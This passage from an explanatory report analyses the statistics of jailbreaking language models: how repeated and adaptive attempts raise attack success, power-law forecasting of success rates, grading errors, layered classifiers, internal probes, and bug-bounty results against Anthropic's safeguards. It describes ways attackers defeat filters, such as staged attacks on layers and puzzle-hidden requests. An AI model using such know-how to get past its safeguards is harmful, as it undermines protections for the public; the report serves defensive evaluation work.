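| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, making 16 times as many attempts led to success on only four more requests. If all requests had been equally difficult, an attack success rate of 5% after five attempts would have risen to 56% after 80. Results for Vicuna, an early open model, were closer to the formula's prediction. Plain repetition therefore works poorly on a model that consistently refuses most requests, but well on one that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with nearly any request.

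Results for Llama 2 are harder to reconcile. Luo and Han found an ASR of 9% after 80 plain attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found no successes when they asked each request once, but an ASR of 50% after 100 attempts under their stricter scoring. An informal review by hand lowered the 50% to about 42%, so a lenient judge cannot explain the whole gap between the two teams. They also used different requests and settings, and either might matter.

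How consistently a model responds to harmful requests also depends on the subject. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models 20 times each, at several temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Even at temperature 0, the decision changed for 5% to 12% of them, partly because of rounding differences and partly because the judge was inconsistent. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. The models seem least consistent where the rule itself is unclear, so an average over all subjects may overstate the danger for the most harmful ones.

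Repeating a request unchanged also brings diminishing returns. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that a substantial part of the increase in success came from going from a small number of answers per request to a moderate number.

For newer commercial models, some of the best figures on repeated attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Unlike in a jailbreak, the victim is the agent's user, but repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success in the same way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which 0.5% of 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. But those successes covered 13 of the 37 harmful actions that contestants were trying to cause.

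Where the agent works can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Willison (2026) describes another test in which 6,000 attempts on an assistant running the same model all failed, but warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

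### Early successes in adaptive attacks

Attackers who adapt to the model's answers also get most of their successes early. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested whether automated attacks could get Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The tests did not include the filters and monitoring used in a finished product.

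Fixed changes to the form of a request, made without regard to the model's answers, succeeded on only 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. These rates are encouraging, but Franco's test did not repeat best-of-N, because it used six set changes on each request, whereas Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random ones.

The most effective attack used a second AI model to revise the input based on the target model's answers. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. The search had at most three steps, each of which could include several attempts. On both Fable models, just over half of the successes came at the first step, compared with about a third if every step had been equally productive. These results don't measure how often an attacker would succeed with many more steps.

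A single rewording, with no search and no feedback from the model, succeeded on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1 and 0.4% of requests to Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference.

Best-of-N successes were also concentrated in the early attempts, over a much longer run. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successes within 10,000 attempts came in the first 100, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. Limiting each request to 100 attempts would have prevented at least 70% of the successes on Gemini but fewer than half of those on Claude and GPT.

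## Why success follows a power law, and what small tests can predict

In the best-of-N experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) rose more slowly than the formula for identical attempts predicts, but it followed a regular pattern. The negative logarithm of the ASR is close to the share of requests for which the attack still fails, when that share is small. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halved it. A quantity that shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts follows a power law. If developers could rely on this pattern, they could make a few hundred attempts and calculate the ASR for 10,000.

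### Exponential for each request, a power law on average

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that the pattern is puzzling. If a request has a fixed *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, or roughly e^(−*pk*), which falls exponentially. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and about one in 23,000 after 1,000. A power law falls far more slowly. The researchers reanalyzed the best-of-N data request by request and found that the chance of total failure did fall exponentially for each one. The slower decline appears only in the average over requests.

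The power law appears in the average because *p* varies enormously between requests. After *k* attempts, an attacker has probably succeeded on requests whose *p* is well above 1/*k* and failed on those whose *p* is well below it, so the share that still resists is close to the share with a *p* below 1/*k*. The requests that still resist mostly have a *p* below 1% after 100 attempts, and below 0.01% after 10,000. The chance that any one request still resists falls exponentially with *k*, but the average across requests falls only as fast as the share with a *p* below 1/*k* shrinks.

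Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose that the density of *p* across requests is close to *C* × *p*^(*b*−1) near zero, for some positive *C* and *b*. Then, for large *k*,

−log(ASR@*k*) ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*^(−*b*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) contains a short derivation. The share of requests that resist *k* attempts, 1 − ASR@*k*, is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over all requests. When *k* is large, only requests with a tiny *p* contribute to it, and for those (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to e^(−*pk*). Substituting *z* = *pk* in the integral takes out a factor of *k*^(−*b*) and leaves *C* times the integral of e^(−*z*) *z*^(*b*−1), which is *C* Γ(*b*).

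The share of requests with a *p* below some small *x* is proportional to *x*^*b*, so the exponent *b* measures how crowded the region near zero is. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the resisting share to a tenth if *b* is 1, but only to half if *b* is 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form if the ASR follows a power law for large *k*.

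One model in the best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Its ASR rose faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack broke every request within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down. (The published ASR of 94% is lower, perhaps because of the successes that the researchers rejected.)

Other sets of requests may not have the distribution that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that it is common in published results because researchers design benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty, and because a striking pattern attracts more interest. If an attacker's list held twenty rewordings of one question, all with a similar *p*, the ASR would instead follow the simple exponential formula.

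### A formula for the attack success rate

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method on the same idea and named it SABER. They assume that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density near zero is proportional to *p*^(α−1), so α does the job of *b*. For large *N*, the formula is

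ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] *N*^(−α).

In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4. The fraction in brackets is then about 1.69, so the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded after *N* attempts is about 1.69 × *N*^(−0.4). This approximation fails for very small *N* (at one attempt it gives a negative ASR). The exact ASR at one attempt is the average *p*, α/(α + β), or 9.1%. The table compares exact values for this distribution with those for a set of requests that all have a *p* of 9.1%.

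| Attempts per request | ASR when *p* varies (α = 0.4, β = 4) | ASR when every *p* is 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these two cases. After 100 attempts per request, one attacker has succeeded on nearly every request, while the other still fails on a quarter of them. That attacker needs about 1,200 attempts per request to reach an ASR of 90%, and about 370,000 to reach 99%.

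Feng and colleagues show that the simple formula does hold with the average *p* if each attempt targets a new request drawn at random, because every attempt then has the same overall chance of success. In this example, 100 such attempts would almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer. Someone who will take any harmful answer finds the easy requests quickly, but someone who needs one particular answer may face a *p* far below the average.

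To use SABER, a tester makes *n* attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The most accurate version then starts from the ASR measured at *n* attempts and projects it forward:

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

For example, if 25% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, about 43% of those will still fail after 1,000. That is 11% of all requests, so the forecast ASR is 89%.

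Feng and colleagues tested the method on the 159 requests from the best-of-N experiment, with three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then used only 100 attempts to predict the ASR at 1,000. The average error across the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the usual formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, although many such requests would succeed within 1,000.

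These forecasts are good, but they extend the test only tenfold. SABER's prediction was too low, which is the more dangerous error, in nine of the 12 combinations. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the true ASR was 88.6%. The beta distribution fit acceptably in nine combinations, by the researchers' own statistical tests. The distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed. If some share π of requests can never succeed, the ASR levels off at 1 − π, and Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case.

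### Why rankings of attacks can reverse

Because the exponent differs between attacks, the better attack at one attempt can be the worse one at 1,000. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the fitted values imply that a trained attacking model succeeds on about 27% of requests at the first attempt and random changes to the text on about 15%. But α is 0.16 for the trained model and 0.37 for the random changes. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore leaves 69% of the resisting requests in place against the first attack and 43% against the second. Random changes overtook the trained model by the 15th attempt, and at 1,000 attempts they had an ASR of 93%, compared with 75%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means faster growth, but their formula and their data both imply the opposite.)

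Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna. One attack led another by 32 points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many answers each could collect. They also reduced the number of separate searches one of the attacks could run, so the number of answers may explain only part of the change. Still, a developer who ranks attacks by their success on a single attempt may prepare for the wrong one.

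### What a small test leaves open

The most common way to forecast a success rate is to plot the results on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through them. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why this often fails in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The plotted points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. In their tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100%. A power law also describes the success rate only at large numbers of attempts, whereas a small test mostly measures how quickly the easy requests succeed.

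Suppose that the share of requests that have not succeeded after *k* attempts is 0.95/*k* + 0.05/*k*^0.1. The first term is much larger at first but shrinks quickly, while the second shrinks slowly. Between one attempt and ten, the share falls from 100% to 13%. A power law fitted to those two points predicts that 0.24% of requests will still not have succeeded after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.6%, about ten times as many.

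Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta distribution, as SABER does, and use most of the testing budget on requests with the fewest successes so far. Over 1,000 attempts, a request is almost certain to succeed at least once whether its *p* is 25% or 75%, but its chance of doing so is much higher at 0.1% than at 0.01%. Their method gave the most accurate predictions across three datasets, including one of harmful requests. They could check it only within 10,000 attempts per request, and they note that companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

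Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that testing more requests cannot remove some of this uncertainty. If testers make *n* attempts at each request, the counts of successes determine only the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*n*. Different distributions of *p* can share all of these averages and still imply different success rates beyond *n* attempts. Except in some special cases, testers cannot determine those rates without an assumption about the distribution, even with an unlimited supply of requests.

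A bound from the same paper shows how large the gap can be. If 100 attempts all fail for half of the requests, the share for which 1,000 attempts all fail can be as high as 50% (if those requests can never succeed) or as low as 0.5^10, about 0.1% (if every request has the same *p*). The ASR at 1,000 attempts is then between 50% and 99.9%. The full success counts usually narrow this range, sometimes by a lot.

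Singh and Singh calculated how much extra attempts per problem narrow the range of possible predictions. They used public records of models solving mathematics and coding problems, with 10,000 attempts at each problem. For Llama 3 70B on one set of mathematics problems, about 3.1% of problems should remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Even with unlimited problems of this kind, a test with 16 attempts per problem could only place that figure between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrinks to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

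Feng and colleagues found that a tester with 10,000 attempts estimates α best by making only ten at each of 1,000 requests. This seems to contradict the previous result because the two rest on different assumptions. If *p* follows a beta distribution, ten attempts per request are enough to find its shape. If it might not, a tester needs more attempts per request to check.

The beta assumption can fail badly. In a set of school mathematics problems, one had an observed success rate of 0.13% and all the others had rates above 20%. A smooth beta curve cannot represent one very hard problem beside 126 easy ones, and its forecast of the share left unsolved was at least 85 times too low. On the harder mathematics problems, the forecast was too high, by about a third for Llama 3 8B. With jailbreaks, the first error would overstate the attacker's eventual success and the second would understate it.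 Developers who rely on a fitted curve should therefore check it against a longer run on at least some of the requests.

### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

A company's risk also depends on how many different inputs its users send. Most may pose no threat to the safeguards, but a larger set is likely to include an input that is better at getting past them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict how effective the worst input will be.

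The researchers start from the elicitation probability of an input, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. An input that doesn't produce the behaviour on one try may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, so this probability is far more informative than the result of one try. They convert each probability *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of inputs.

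In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log *q* for the worst input by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−3. Then −log *q* has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Another fall of a quarter gives 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, for the worst of 10,000 inputs, and the next gives about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

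To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude trained only to be helpful to write 100,000 inputs for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used a small sample of these inputs to forecast how bad the worst input in a larger set would be. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and across all test sizes 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

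Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a problem is remote or close, but it's a wide margin for showing that a risk is below a fixed limit. Some errors were much larger, since the average across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The main tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute without sampling any answers. A model can word the same information in many other ways, so these probabilities understate how often the model would give it. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers and checked whether they contained a telling keyword. In that test, the method correctly predicted, three times out of four, when the worst input would work more than half the time.

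We can also use the same data to forecast the chance that at least one input produces a harmful answer when each is tried once. This chance can be high even if each input is unlikely to work. If 100,000 inputs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

All these forecasts assume that the inputs in the test and the inputs after release come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model. An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption by looking for inputs unlike the ones in the test. For instance, results from the standard best-of-N attack on Cygnet would not have been enough to predict how well the adapted version worked. Kazdan and colleagues similarly exclude adaptive jailbreaking from their method because it makes *p* depend on what happened before. Jones and colleagues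 suggest updating forecasts from live traffic, which would catch gradual changes in what users send but would help less against an attacker who finishes developing a method elsewhere before using it.

### How many clean trials it takes

A developer who doesn't trust extrapolation can test directly, but detecting rare failures takes many trials. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability *p* is the value that would give a clean result 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3.

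| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

Keeping the chance of a success below 1% over 10,000 attempts requires a *p* of no more than about one in a million, and showing that a safeguard achieves this takes about three million trials without a failure. At an illustrative one cent per trial, testing one request would cost $30,000. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. To have a good chance of passing, a safeguard needs a *p* well below one in a million. Even if *p* is one in ten million, three million trials have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure.

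The bound applies only to what the trials sampled. If a developer spreads three million trials over 3,000 requests and sees no successes, the average *p* is at most about one in a million, but each request has had only 1,000 trials, so its bound is 0.3%. A request with a *p* of one in 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of passing the test.

Developers can use fewer samples with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. It then samples answers from this version and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original would produce each of those a thousandth as often, the estimate of *p* is 0.01%.

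The researchers report estimating probabilities of about one in 10,000 from only 500 samples, whereas 500 trials of the original model with no failures would only show that *p* is below about 0.6%. However, the estimate will probably be too low if the original model has ways of failing that the unsafe version rarely shows. The method also estimates *p* for one given input at a time, so it greatly reduces the number of samples needed to test an input but doesn't help to find the inputs that an attacker would use.

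### Grading errors in long tests

In a test of this size, another model normally decides which answers count as harmful. When it wrongly marks a harmless answer as harmful, it records a false success, and these add up over a test just as an attacker's successes do. If the grader makes this error with probability *f*, independently each time, Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of at least one false success in *K* attempts at 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*.

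A grader with an *f* of one in 1,000 rarely reports a false success on a single answer, but over 1,000 attempts it would report at least one on 63% of requests, and over 10,000 attempts on nearly all of them. These errors also distort the forecasts, because a request with a true *p* of zero appears to have a *p* of *f*. The values of *p* near zero determine the power law, so the fitted power law partly reflects the grader's errors. In Feng and colleagues' tests of random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR at 1,000 attempts was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to the other. Both figures can't be correct under the same definition of success, and a forecast fitted to either judge's verdicts will reproduce that judge's errors.

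In a test of three million trials meant to show that *p* is below one in a million, a grader with an *f* of one in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms. People would have to read all of them, because any one might be a real failure. Missed failures are harder to notice. If the grader catches only half of the harmful answers, a clean result over *n* trials supports a bound of about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so the developer needs six million trials to support the same claim. A grader that never recognises one type of harmful answer is worse still, because it will miss that type however long the test runs.

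## Layered filters and the cost of finding a reusable bypass

Refusal training alone may never bring *p* down to the one in a million that a defender may need, and confirming a rate that low takes millions of trials. Adding classifiers around the model is easier, because an attempt has to get past all of them. If three layers each miss 1% of harmful attempts and their misses are independent, all three miss one attempt in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). A developer can check a 1% miss rate with a few hundred trials per layer.

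Multiplying the miss rates works only if the second layer's rate describes the attacks that got past the first, which may be much harder to catch than attacks in general. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured what each layer of an Anthropic system added. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. Both learned from examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted content. The researchers ran a sample of real attacks against the model with more and more of its defences in place.

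| Defences | Attacks that succeeded | Share of the previous row's successes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 16% | |
| Refusal training | about 14% | 88% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 14% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 25% |

The output classifier let through a quarter of the attacks that had beaten all the other defences. It may catch far more than three-quarters of attacks in general, but a quarter is the right figure to use when multiplying the layers' failure rates. Even with no defences, only 16% of the attacks succeeded, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until the answers contained little of use.

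### When layers miss the same attacks

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have a similar problem with backup equipment. Three emergency pumps rarely break down by coincidence, but one flood can stop them all. The engineers' beta-factor model attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to shared causes that disable every component at once, and treats the rest as independent. If each of three layers misses with probability *q*, then

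P(all three miss) = β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]³.

With *q* at 1% and β at 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is less than one in a million. The three layers together miss about one attempt in 1,000, a thousand times as many as if their misses were independent.

| Design | All misses independent | A tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, each missing 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
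| Five layers, each missing 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers, each missing 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding more layers of the same kind soon stops helping. Making the layers less alike helps more. Cutting β, the share of misses that the layers have in common, from 10% to 1% lowers the combined miss rate about as much as cutting every layer's own miss rate tenfold. ARI's five layers, each stopping 90% of attacks, would let through about 1% of attacks if they shared a tenth of their misses, instead of the 0.001% that ARI calculated.

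Classifiers can miss the same attacks for many reasons. Two classifiers trained on the same examples tend to have the same gaps, and neither will reliably catch a subject that the written rules leave out. Software bugs can also disable a layer. During testing of Anthropic's system, a bug let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report that benefited from the bug looked at first like a universal jailbreak.

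The beta-factor model was also built for accidents, such as a flood that disables three pumps at once. An attacker deliberately searches for a weakness that the layers share, so a β measured on ordinary attacks is probably too low for a determined attacker. Attackers can also use a staged attack to defeat the layers one at a time. The nonprofit research group FAR.AI reports in *Model Evaluation* that such an attack succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios in which conventional attacks on the same layered defences had always failed.

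### Probes inside the model

Giving a classifier different evidence can reduce the overlap. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which score how harmful an exchange looks by taking a weighted sum of the main model's internal values at each token. An external classifier must process the text separately, but a probe reuses calculations the main model has already made, so it adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas even a small external classifier needs about 8 billion.

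The researchers compared the classifiers' scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with a small external classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two external classifiers, even though the two external classifiers cost more to run. The probe was trained on the same kind of examples as the others, so the difference seems to come from its use of the model's internal activations.

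This is good evidence that probes make layers less alike, but it has two limits. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are. The exchanges were also old, and the people who wrote them had not been trying to beat a probe. People who set out to beat both kinds of classifier might find more attacks that both miss. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that this would be difficult because internal states are much harder to manipulate than a model's output.

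Adding a classifier does not always add a barrier. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues arranged theirs in a cascade, where a cheap first stage reads all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive second stage. An attack on a cascade succeeds if *either* stage misses it. If each stage missed 1% independently, the cascade would miss about 2%, whereas two classifiers that could each block any exchange would miss 0.01%.

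The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive, and it can be, because its false positives only trigger a second check. In the final design, a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which weights the probe's score and an external classifier's score nearly equally. The system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalates. If each layer were a full barrier, any of them could refuse an exchange, so every new layer would add false positives.

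### Why a weaker filter always has holes

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), coauthored by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that any filter with less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful input, however good its training data. The proof uses puzzles that take a certain amount of computation to solve. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside such a puzzle. A model with enough computing power can solve the puzzle and read the request, but a weaker filter cannot tell this input from one that hides a harmless request, so it has to allow both or block both.

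The theorem proves that a bypass exists, but it does not show that finding or using one is easy. For a bypass to work, the guarded model must solve the puzzle and still give a useful answer, and that answer must get past any classifier that reads outputs. A developer can also block inputs that the filter cannot interpret, though this means refusing some legitimate ones, or spend more computing power on suspicious exchanges, as a cascade does. The theorem concerns filters outside the model, whereas a probe reads the model's internal state after the model has decoded the request, so the puzzle may no longer hide the request from the probe.

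Developers who rely on weaker external filters should therefore assume that some bypass exists and ask how much an attacker would have to spend to find it.

### From attempts to searches

Nearly the whole cost of a universal jailbreak is the cost of finding it. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of one in 100,000 of succeeding and costs one cent. An attacker who starts afresh for every request pays $1,000 per answer on average, or $100,000 for 100 answers. If the attacker can instead find a universal jailbreak for $10,000, the 100 answers cost a few dollars more, and the next 100 are almost free. Anyone else who learns the method doesn't have to pay for the search.

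The defender's most useful figure is then the average effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, rather than *p*. If a share *u* of the methods an attacker might try are universal jailbreaks, and testing one method takes effort *c*, the search takes *c*/*u* on average. Testing a method takes more than one attempt because the attacker has to see it work on several different requests. Researchers have measured the effort of the search in attempts, hours of skilled work and dollars.

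Sharma and colleagues give three reasons to concentrate on universal jailbreaks when the danger is a novice making a weapon. Novices cannot check the answers, so they need a method that reliably produces correct ones. They also need help with most of the steps, and that help has to be detailed. The researchers illustrate the second reason with a simple model in which an attacker without a universal jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting every answer is 0.6% for a ten-step process and about one in 27,000 for 20 steps. The model assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and it leaves out what a person might work out from partial answers, so the real protection is probably weaker.

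### The bug bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers on people twice, and accounts of the two tests are easy to mix up.

The first was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could resubmit a report once after learning which of their answers had passed. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model would give.

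None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task (90% interval: 3,200 to 7,400). Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading more than the classifiers, for example with very long answers that earned points for loosely related detail.

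This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public app. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the result shows what classifiers can do when false positives hardly matter. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. In automated tests, it cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

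Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the second test, a public demonstration. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000. When Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty had produced one universal jailbreak, it seems to have meant this demonstration.

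The results don't show that the stricter prototype was unbreakable while the public system was not. Even if participants in the bounty had found universal jailbreaks at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have had about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,700 hours.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those people found.

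### The system of January 2026

Further testing showed that the first design was vulnerable because it judged inputs and outputs separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. They then built the cascade to reduce computation, and finally added the probe.

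For each design, they paid red-teamers to look for methods that worked on eight target questions. They counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The table gives their counts, with 95% intervals calculated by assuming that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that occur independently at a constant rate.

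| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | 95% interval | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.050% |

The final system's rate is a little over a quarter of its predecessor's, but the intervals overlap almost completely. The last interval is so wide because a single discovery is consistent with an expected count anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. Intervals can overlap even when the true rates differ, so a direct comparison is fairer. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, rather than one. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because if the two systems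 were equally strong, a split at least as favourable to the new one as 13 to 1 would occur about 15% of the time.

The evidence for the exchange classifier is better. Testers found eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three designs that read questions and answers in context. If these designs were no stronger than the previous generation, a result this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as interchangeable, but one patient expert can send thousands while pursuing a single idea. The questions, payments and guarded model also changed between some tests.

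Search times followed a similar pattern. Four of the methods that beat the previous generation got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one such method worked against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding any, though its one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

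In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the bounty programme found a way to get answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade without the probe. Yet a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system, which includes the probe, faced only about a third as many attempts, so its clean record is weaker evidence of security than the record of the version the experts broke.

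The reductions in computing overhead and refusals are more certain than the gain in security. The final system's computing overhead is 3.5% of the previous generation's. Its refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background without blocking anything. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the first published system's 0.38%, but the drop from the previous generation in the same comparison is about a third. Even at 0.05%, a service that handles ten million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them. Many of these would come from people with harmless purposes, which is one reason not to ban a user for a single flag.

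Some attacks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's figures come from its own tests of its own models. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), compares models from four companies under similar conditions. The researchers broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 components, which can be combined in more than 10^8 ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

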